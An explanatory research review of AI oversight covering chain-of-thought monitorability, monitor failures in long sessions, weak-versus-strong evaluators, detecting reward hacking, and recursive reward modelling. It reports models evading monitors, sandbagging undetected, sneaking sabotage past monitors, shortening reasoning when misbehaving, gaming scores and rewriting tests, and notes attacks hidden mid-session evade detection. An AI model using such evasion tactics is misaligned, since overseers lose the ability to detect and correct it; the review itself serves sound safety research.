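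*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model that writes down a plan only from habit could stop doing so. If it cannot carry out the plan without writing, an evaluator has a better chance of seeing the plan. In the tests with side tasks, evaluators that read the chain of thought did much better when the agent believed its notes were private, which suggests that even those older models held something back when they knew of the evaluator.

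Before Astra, OpenAI's research had been fairly reassuring. OpenAI followed the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 and concluded from average results that training had not materially reduced monitorability, the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its behaviour. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and less revealing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay that quotes the model's system card, reports that among chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only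 1.7%.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, according to the system card, Astra was also significantly less monitorable at most output lengths when the evaluator saw the full context, including Astra's actions. When OpenAI told it to evade its evaluators, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. An OpenAI researcher says, however, that monitors that read both reasoning and actions still work reliably in practice.

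Most of this evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same essay describes cases in which Astra was told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and it shortened that reasoning more when it was doing something wrong.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. When it gave Astra an extra mathematics problem to solve covertly, a monitor checking for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI infers that the risk is largely limited to misconduct that needs little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the reasoning a plan requires need not be incriminating. Someone plotting a revolution could use a notebook for train times without mentioning the revolution. This is a good objection because the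 monitor in OpenAI's test was checking specifically for mathematics, which is hard to disguise as anything else.

OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability and says that neither changes to the model's architecture nor training pressure on its reasoning caused it. The essay argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. If OpenAI is right, each more capable model may be harder to monitor in this way, and evaluators will have to rely more on actions and system records. Evaluators that read only actions reportedly did better on Astra than on earlier models, but actions often cannot show whether a model failed a test on purpose.

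### Very long sessions

Agent sessions are now long enough that their length alone can make evaluators miss dangerous actions. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) notes that coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of evaluators rarely used more than 100,000. Martin and Roger placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity from real Claude Code sessions before transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The models' instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for its own after-the-fact monitoring.

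Evaluators did worst when the attack was in the middle of the session. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after it, an evaluator without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. An agent that could not normally get past the evaluator might succeed by waiting until late in a long session.

Length can also cause the opposite error. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, artificially lengthened sessions from a bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard evaluators gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this ranking.

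Evaluators differ in how well they judge long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Because their short-session scores did not predict this drop, a developer has to test an evaluator on sessions as long as those it will evaluate in use.

Martin and Roger tried several remedies. Reminding the evaluator after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped it catch obvious attacks but not subtle ones. Training GPT-4.1 on sessions with planted one-line attacks made it much better at finding similar attacks, but didn't significantly improve its performance on the firewall transcripts. Running the evaluator more often during a session helped because the evaluator could catch an action while it was still recent.

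Frequent checks take a lot of computation if the evaluator rereads the whole session each time. In a session of 1,000 actions at 800 tokens each, one reading at the end covers 800,000 tokens, while a full rereading after every action covers about 400 million. Checking after every 50 actions reduces the total to 8.4 million, about ten times as many as a single reading, and reusing stored computation could reduce the work further. Reading only the latest part would take even less computation, but the evaluator would lose the earlier actions that make a later one suspicious. Martin and Roger tested only attacks that occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and they expect that attacks spread across a whole session could be even harder to detect.

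## How much weaker the evaluator can be

Rereading long sessions takes a lot of computation, so developers have a strong reason to use a small model as the evaluator. How much worse it performs than a large one depends on how hard the misconduct is to recognise and on whether the agent is making honest mistakes or trying to avoid detection.

### What a small model saves and misses

Evaluator models differ widely in price. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research planted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions in real coding sessions, then had 16 models rate their severity on a scale of 1 to 10 across 2,904 sessions. One rating cost about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 with Claude Opus 4.8, so reviewing 10,000 sessions would cost about $400 and $4,200 respectively.

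A cheaper model is not always faster. A typical rating took about 36 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash but 20 seconds with Opus 4.7, which wrote little reasoning before it answered. Apollo is not fully confident in these timings.

The small models were worse than Opus 4.8 at ranking sessions by severity. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with Apollo's reference ratings and 0 means no relationship, Opus 4.8 scored 0.89 without extended reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored between 0.67 and 0.72. Extended reasoning added 0.06 to 0.09 to the small models' scores and about 0.01 to that of Opus 4.8, so it closed only part of the gap.

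These three models went wrong in different ways. Haiku mostly failed to flag violations, GPT-5.4 Mini flagged them but treated them as minor, and Flash-Lite often graded how well the agent had done its task. Because models have different biases, averaging the ratings of two cheap models often gave better ratings than using one expensive model. One pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost $0.044 per session. However, other language models produced the reference ratings, so a high score shows agreement with those models and may not mean that a rating is right.

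A developer can also save money by using cheap checks to choose which sessions a stronger model reads, as in the layered system that OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes.

A model's size only partly predicts how well it works as an evaluator. *Can weak AI watch strong AI*, a pilot with 20 programming tasks, tested several evaluators on work by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught one of the eight runs with planted misconduct, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama caught four. Qwen3.6, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, caught six and raised no false alarms. The larger Llama also flagged 42% of the runs presumed honest, and nearly all of those flags were correct because the agent had rewritten the tests its code was supposed to pass. The pilot suggests that newer small models make better evaluators, but it has too few cases to establish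 this.

A weak evaluator is also easier to trust. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* argues that a model that can't plan a deception is very unlikely to be secretly working against its developer. Developers can test for that ability, but they have no reliable test for whether a capable model is honest.

### Oversight as a contest of skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how fast oversight fails as the agent pulls ahead. They treat it as a game between an agent, which they call Houdini, and an evaluator, which they call the Guard. Each has an Elo rating, the kind of skill score that chess players have. If the agent's rating at the game is A and the evaluator's is E, the chance that the evaluator wins is

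1 / (1 + 10^((A − E)/400)).

The evaluator has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal, 24% if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which can differ from general ability. A model's skill stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises with general ability above some threshold, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a counting game, where skill levelled off once a model had discovered the known winning strategy.

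A gap in general ability matters more in some games than in others. The researchers ran four games with up to 14 models and measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers.

| Game | The evaluator's job | Evaluator's skill as general ability rises | Agent's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find a secret enemy among them through discussion and votes | Rises faster than the agent's | Rises |
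| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company, with a third model as referee | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

The backdoor game most closely resembles checking a coding agent, and its result looks the most worrying. The agent had up to five attempts to alter a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on an input the agent had chosen. If every attempt failed, the agent lost before the evaluator read anything. More capable agents won more often because they produced more working backdoors. The evaluator was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

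The steep rise in the agents' skill therefore reflects better programming and doesn't show that stronger agents were better at hiding. The game also has no penalty for false alarms, so an evaluator that called every program malicious would never lose.

### A chain of evaluators

If the capability gap is too wide for one evaluator, a developer could try to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted evaluator of the next, and so on up to the agent. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

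Let *g* be the gap in general rating between the first evaluator and the agent, and *n* the number of links. Let *h* be the evaluator's head start, meaning its lead at the game when both players have the same general ability. If one point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

(1 + 10^((g/n − h)/400))^(−n).

With two links and a 400-point gap in general ability, each evaluator faces a model 200 points above it. If the game gives evaluators a 400-point head start, each one is 200 points ahead at the game and wins 76% of the time. Both evaluators win 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single evaluator facing the whole gap. Without a head start, each evaluator wins only 24% of the time, and both win less often than a single evaluator would.

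| Links | Success with no head start | Success with a 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

So a chain helps when the task already favours the evaluator, but too many links waste the benefit. A developer might gain more by changing the task in the evaluator's favour, for instance by limiting what the agent can do or requiring it to submit work in a form that is easy to check.

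Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate at a 400-point gap for the four games they tested, using the best number of links. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

The researchers got all these estimates by extending their fitted lines to 400 points, because the tested models spanned only 274, from a Llama model with three billion parameters to the GPT-4o of early 2025. In the actual backdoor matches, even the strongest agents won little more than half their games against the weakest evaluators. The 10% estimate depends on agents continuing to improve at the same steep rate.

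The games also differ from real oversight because the agents misbehaved only when the researchers told them to. The calculation treats the links as independent, whereas in a real chain, a flaw that one evaluator missed could make the next evaluator less reliable. The formula helps show what makes a gap easier or harder to bridge, but the percentages are not forecasts for today's agents.

### Gaming the score or just failing

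In ordinary work, an evaluator also has to avoid flagging honest mistakes. An agent may overstate its progress because it gamed its score (reward hacking) or because it made a mistake. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether small evaluators could distinguish the two.

The agent had to match four customer orders with their delivery records. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat in two ways, by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without recording valid delivery evidence.

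Agents that behave very differently can get the same score. In a scripted example with six orders, one agent did three properly and removed the others from its list. A second did three properly and marked all six complete. A third tried to do all six but made mistakes on three. Each scored 100% and had done half the work correctly, but only the first two had gamed the score.

Kezendirane replayed the actions in each run to establish what had happened. He then undid the suspected manipulation and recalculated the score to see whether the manipulation had raised it. Of 60 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, 14 contained an attempt to game the score, 35 were honest failures, and nine were honest successes. He excluded the other two because they involved a different trick.

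Each evaluator read the full record of the agent's actions and a list of what each action changed. One prompt named the two forbidden actions and asked for a checklist. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Evaluator | Prompt | Attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Checklist | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
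| Llama 3B | Effect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | Checklist | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Checklist | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

The AUC compares the 14 attempts with the 29 honest failures that scored higher than their real progress, which are the hardest to tell apart from the attempts.

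Changing the prompt mostly changed how readily the 8B model flagged things. With the checklist, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts, but only 13 of its 37 flags were right, and four of the wrong ones were on honest successes. With the effect prompt, it raised no false alarms but missed ten attempts. With the same prompt, nine out of ten of Gemini's flags were right, though it missed five attempts.

More evidence did not help the 8B model. When Kezendirane removed the list of changes and left only the record of actions, the checklist version caught 10 attempts instead of 13, but its false alarms on honest failures fell from 20 to 10. In a later set of 300 runs by a smaller agent, the same evaluator flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores cannot explain the false alarms, and the model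 seems to have treated ordinary work as suspicious.

The study is small and has one author. With only 14 attempts, Gemini's AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. The study used one artificial task and weak agents. When Kezendirane removed the opportunities to cheat, the 8B agent completed two tasks out of ten, while Gemini completed nine.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how much weaker than its agent an evaluator can safely be. Gemini was much stronger than the agent it checked, and the 8B evaluator was a compressed copy of the agent's own model reading the record in a fresh context. Only the 3B evaluator was weaker than the agent, and it performed at or near chance. Gemini also came from a different developer, so strength alone may not explain its better results. It was strong only compared with the agent, and the version used, Flash-Lite, is one of the models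 that Apollo Research advises against using as the only judge of coding sessions.

### Fixed rules and an unfamiliar trick

The two rules in the last row of the table are ordinary program code. One checks whether the agent removed an unfinished order that the task required, and the other checks whether it marked an order complete without valid evidence. These checks take almost no compute, and the agent can't change their results by writing something persuasive. But their near-perfect result was almost guaranteed, because Kezendirane used the same two definitions to decide which runs counted as attempts.

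Rules can only catch tricks that somebody has thought of. To test an unfamiliar trick, Kezendirane scripted runs in which the agent added orders that were not part of its task. Suppose the agent has finished two of the four required orders, for a score of 50%. If it then adds and completes two easy orders, it has finished four of six, and its score rises to 67% with no further progress on the task. Neither the rules nor any prompt mentioned this trick.

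The rules missed every case, as expected. Gemini also missed all five cases in the first test and all 25 in a repeat. It usually described the extra orders accurately but classified the run as an unfinished task. It did this even with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score, a definition that plainly covered the trick.

The 8B model did better. Reading only the record of actions, it flagged all 25 cases in the repeat and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But every explanation it gave was that the agent had removed required orders from its list, which had not happened. Such an evaluator could still be useful as an alarm, but a person who relied on its explanation would look for the wrong problem. Its accuracy also depended on its input. When the list of changes was added, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

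Other evaluators have noticed an action and then excused it. In one of Apollo Research's sessions, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent ran a full production process that changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2 out of 10, against a reference rating of 8. The stronger Opus 4.8 rated it 5. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode were similar.

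Gemini and the rules together caught all 14 attempts in the original runs, with one false alarm, but would still have missed the unfamiliar trick. Kezendirane suggests, but has not tested, asking the evaluator to recalculate the score without the questionable action. This would replace a vague judgement about manipulation with a calculation, although many real tasks have no score to recalculate.

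### The strongest model or a weaker one

Developers disagree about how strong an evaluator should be, partly because they worry about different failures. Those who mainly fear that the evaluator will miss something want the strongest model available, while those who fear that it might be working against them have a reason to prefer a weaker one.

The argument for a strong evaluator is that it detects problems better. Trębacz and colleagues say, without giving figures, that more powerful models in OpenAI's tests were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. Weaker models may also gain less from a better monitoring strategy. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five strategies and found that weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini improved less than stronger ones with every strategy. However, Kezendirane cites work by Kale and colleagues in which a structured way of reading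 transcripts let weaker models monitor stronger agents.

The main reason to use a weaker evaluator is that a developer can more easily rule out deliberate sabotage. A strong model might understand that it is overseeing another AI and let harmful actions through while appearing to do its job. If tests show that a weaker model cannot plan this, the developer can at least treat its mistakes as unintentional. A weaker model is also cheap enough to check every action, so people examine only the few it flags.

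But a model too weak to plan a subtle attack may well be too weak to notice one. The argument for trusting weak models will also hold only for a limited time, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog acknowledges, because developers will eventually have to choose between models weak enough to trust and models too capable to trust. If agents keep improving and the trusted evaluator doesn't, the gap between them will widen.

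*Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* proposes using planted misconduct to test a strong model only for the job of monitoring, on the grounds that this takes less effort than proving the model trustworthy in general. A strong model might recognise the planted cases and behave well only during the test, so the essay proposes removing information that would help it distinguish a test from real use. How well this works depends on how realistic the planted cases are, and a more capable evaluator will be harder to fool.

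The evidence favours the stronger model for catching the failures that developers report most often, such as the misunderstandings and excessive zeal that Google DeepMind found, because catching them requires good judgement about what the user wanted. No study described here measures how often a capable evaluator deliberately lets harm through, so the benefit of choosing a weaker one only because it is easier to trust is unknown.

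A developer worried about both dangers can use both models and let either one stop an action. The weaker model could then block an action even if a dishonest strong evaluator approved it. But every false alarm from the weaker model would also stop work. The 8B evaluator flagged 20 of 35 honest failures when it was set to catch most attempts, and a model like that would make the arrangement unusable. A weaker model's false alarms may therefore rule it out even if its miss rate is acceptable.

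## Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, a person remains the judge but gets help from agents that people have already trained on easier tasks. Leike and colleagues proposed the method for tasks whose results people cannot judge alone. They present it as a research direction and say that it may not work.

### The loop

1. People judge the results of a task they can assess unaided, such as summarising one chapter of a book.
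2. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements.
3. They use the reward model's scores to train an agent, A1, to do the task.
4. People move on to a harder task, such as judging a whole novel. A1 summarises text, looks up facts or works on part of the problem, and the people give the verdict.
5. Developers use these assisted verdicts to train a new reward model, and use that to train a second agent, A2, to do the harder task.
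6. A2 helps people judge a still harder task, and the cycle repeats.

A1 only has to help someone judge a novel, not write one. The method requires the agent that helps with evaluation to have a simpler and narrower task than the agent being evaluated. As the cycle continues, people do a smaller share of the judging. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them.

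The helper has a different job from the agent but may be a similar model. In the loop above, it is an earlier agent, often from the same line of models. Leike and colleagues also allow for training all the agents together, with shared weights or even as copies of one model.

### Judging a novel

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Without help, a person would have to read every book in full to judge the agent's work. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.

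Each of these jobs can be split further. Suppose the person wants to know whether the ending, which reveals that the queen is a poisoner, makes sense.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Is this a good novel? | The person, using the helpers' reports |
| Does the ending follow from the plot? | A helper that reads the chapter summaries and the answers below |
| Could the queen have known about the poison? | A helper that compares notes on the chapters in which she appears |
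| What does the queen learn in chapter 12? | A helper that reads only chapter 12 |

A person can check the last answer by reading one chapter, so people need no assistance to train the helper that gives it. Once they trust that helper, they can use its answers to train the helper one row up. The person at the top still has to decide how much a weak ending matters in an otherwise well-written book.

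### What the method assumes

Recursive reward modelling assumes that a reward model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that judging work is easier than doing it. It also assumes that people can split a judgement into parts without leaving anything out. If an agent is writing a novel and nobody checks whether it copies passages from other books, the agent can copy them and still score well. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of questions and another could look for omissions. This should help, but the second agent may overlook the same thing as the first.

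Some flaws are also hard to find by looking at the parts separately. In the earlier example of a code change that could conflict with another team's service, one helper could correctly approve the new code and another the service, but somebody would still have to check whether the code and the service worked together.

The case for thinking that the method could cover a wide range of tasks comes from an analogy with logic. When a person judges alone, the agent has to find a design x that passes the person's test φ, which logicians write as ∃x φ(x). With a helper that looks for objections, the statement becomes

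∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

or "there is a design x that survives every objection y". Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every". Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations. But the analogy assumes that the helper finds the best objection whenever one exists, so it describes what ideal agents could do.

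### How errors build up

Suppose each level of helpers is 98% reliable, errors at different levels are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that all *n* levels work is then 0.98^n, which is about 90% for five levels. Reliability falls faster if each judgement needs several correct answers. With four answers that are each 98% reliable, the chance that all four are right is only about 92% at a single level.

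Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate like this or whether the training could correct itself. They suggest replacing single agents with groups, and training agents to look for and counteract mistakes.

| Levels | No correction | A checker catches half the errors | Majority vote of three independent helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
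| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 98.8% |

The results in the last column look excellent because they depend on the three helpers making independent errors. Three copies of one model often make the same mistake, and then a vote doesn't correct it. In recursive reward modelling, separation matters most for avoiding these shared mistakes.

Shared errors have a less obvious effect on the first column. If every level misjudged the same 2% of cases, the whole chain would still be right 98% of the time, but no level could catch another's mistakes. An agent in training could also learn to produce more of these cases, because they earn undeserved reward.

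Leike and colleagues think developers could argue that the whole hierarchy is safe, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction, if they could keep the total error within a limit. People can judge the first agent, and each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train the next. No one has established such a limit for real agents.

### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modelling is a version of iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of the current model simpler questions and combining the replies. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use this slightly better model to answer slightly harder questions.

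In the basic form of amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls "imitative amplification", the person divides the work of finding an answer, and the model learns to imitate the result. Recursive reward modelling differs mainly in that the person divides the work of judging instead. The agent can reach its result in any way that scores well, which gives it more room to outperform people but also to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

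*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 40 shuffles, the model could ask where the item is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as when the researchers gave it the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples of correct answers.

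Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers from the level below. The experiment also left out the hardest part of the method, because a short program split the questions in place of a person. The researchers acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can split up realistic tasks. They sketch how a person might compare two designs for a public transport system by asking about cost, reliability and which passengers each design would serve badly.

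### Summarising books

The first large test with human judges used novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into sections and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people compared alternative summaries with the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made up of summaries, so people could judge quickly without having read the book. The researchers estimate that judgements from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

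For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than human-written summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

The whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the model's work on any single step, as we would expect if errors build up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only a short section and reported a marriage proposal. A judge one level up would see only the summary and could not tell that it was wrong. Working in steps lets a judge trace the claim back to the original passage, but the judge would first need a reason to suspect it.

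Other information disappeared because no single step needed it. A novel may show growing resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A model also trained on the upper levels did no better than one trained only on the opening sections and the first summary that combined them.

This was a partial test of recursive reward modelling. The researchers decided in advance how to split the task, and one model did the work at every level. They had tried separate models for the first two levels, but a single model worked better. The helper and the agent therefore shared all their weights, and the summaries contained whatever mistakes that model tended to make.

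### Critics for code

Three years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to help people judge code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a permitted folder. Its code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that somebody could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name.

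To create training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model and CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could judge whether a critique had found it.

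CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false reports and trivial complaints. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false claims. They deleted the model's comments fairly often and added their own less often.

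The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice flaws, because CriticGPT had already picked out suspicious-looking answers. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique.

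CriticGPT and the research versions of ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model and were then trained for different tasks. Specialised training helped CriticGPT find planted bugs. The researchers estimate that matching its performance without that training would have taken about 30 times as much initial training. The study does not show whether a critic from a different model family would have found other bugs.

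McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling. They did not complete the loop by training a new coding agent on the assisted judgements to see whether it wrote better code. The code samples were also short, and the critic could not search a larger project.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to judge, somebody can critique the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes judging easier. The 32 participants worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered the questions directly. Others read two people's answers, explained which reasoning they trusted and gave their own answer. A third group read two of these critiques along with the original answers and did the same.

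Accuracy rose at each stage, but later reviewers also had more people's work to draw on. The researchers therefore compared the critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Exam task | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
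| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |

A critique of critiques scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher than a single answer, but at most 4 points higher than a vote among critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so one question is about 1.6 points, and only the mathematics result stands out. Most of the improvement seems to come from having more opinions, and less of it from the extra level of critique.

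People then reviewed the work of AI models on questions that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics questions, people alone answered 44% correctly, and the model Qwen2.5-72B answered 63% correctly. Reviewing pairs of the model's answers raised people's accuracy to 69%, and reviewing its critiques raised it to 70%. A third level, which added another round of critique, lowered it to 66%. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task. These results are encouraging for one or two levels but give little reason to expect a long chain to keep helping. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got wrong, which are where people most need a way to notice its mistakes.

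Models did much worse when they had to write all the critiques themselves. On hard questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98% of the time when both answers it reviewed were right, 56% of the time when only one was right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. Further critiques barely changed these figures. The same model had written the answers and the critiques, so another level added little new information. Both Qwen models are now old, and newer ones may be better critics.

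### Making critics prove their claims

Training a model to find faults can teach it to invent them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a model that grades mathematical proofs. If the grader is rewarded only for giving the right score, it can correctly mark a proof as flawed while describing a flaw that isn't there. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to critique the grader's critiques, checking whether each reported flaw exists and justifies the score, and used its feedback to train the grader.

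Another safeguard is to require evidence that is easier to check than the claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a failing test, a counterexample or a contradiction between two passages. A judge who cannot solve the problem may still be able to run the test. Requiring a witness reduces the number of invented faults, but it does not help with real faults the critic missed.

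Repeating a check can catch some errors that a single check misses. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) accepts a solution to a mathematical olympiad problem only if it passes five checks by the model that wrote it. If each check had an independent 20% chance of missing an error, only about 0.03% of flawed solutions would pass all five. But a model that misses an error because it doesn't understand the mathematics may miss it every time. The researchers report that their checker seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often.

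*Veritas* (2026) applies the same demand for proof to the programs that grade agents' work, which are used to train or test many agents. The Veritas auditor reads a grading program, looks for wrong solutions that the program would accept, and counts a flaw only after running such a solution and seeing it pass. It examined 106 programming tasks from the DeepSWE collection. The graders for 36 of them gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditor had removed one block of its changes.

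Other graders failed because the people who wrote them left out part of the judgement, the danger Leike and colleagues identified in splitting up an evaluation. One program graded an agent on sorting financial transactions by customer. It compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so an agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and get full marks. The auditor shows that a helper can find such gaps in a list of checks, at least where it can run the solution and see the result.

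*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for models that score each step of a solution comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a checkable answer. Much of an agent's work is harder to check. The paper considers it premature to rank step-scoring models, recursive reward modelling and debate against one another for use with production agents.

A helper may also be useful without being able to judge the whole task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model wrote critiques and a stronger model used them to revise its work. The weak model had to suggest a useful direction for the revision, not solve the problem or give a verdict. Its critiques improved the stronger model's results on reasoning and alignment tests, provided they were good enough, so the researchers filtered out poor ones before using the rest for training. This strengthens the case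 for weak helpers, but something still has to recognise misleading critiques.

### Whether people correct their helpers

In recursive reward modelling, a person makes the final judgement with help from an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given an answer with a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI. Their approval would then add nothing to the AI's own judgement.

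*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 35,613 judgements by 416 people on safety-related tasks. People and models made different mistakes, so there was considerable room for them to improve on each other. But with the kinds of assistance the researchers tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

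Help from an AI can raise a person's overall accuracy even as the person catches fewer of the AI's errors, because the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI judges 90 of 100 cases correctly. A person working alone gets 70 of those 90 right, along with six of the ten that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 76. With the AI's help, the person gets 87 of the 90 right but only two of the ten, for a total of 89, which is slightly worse than the AI alone.

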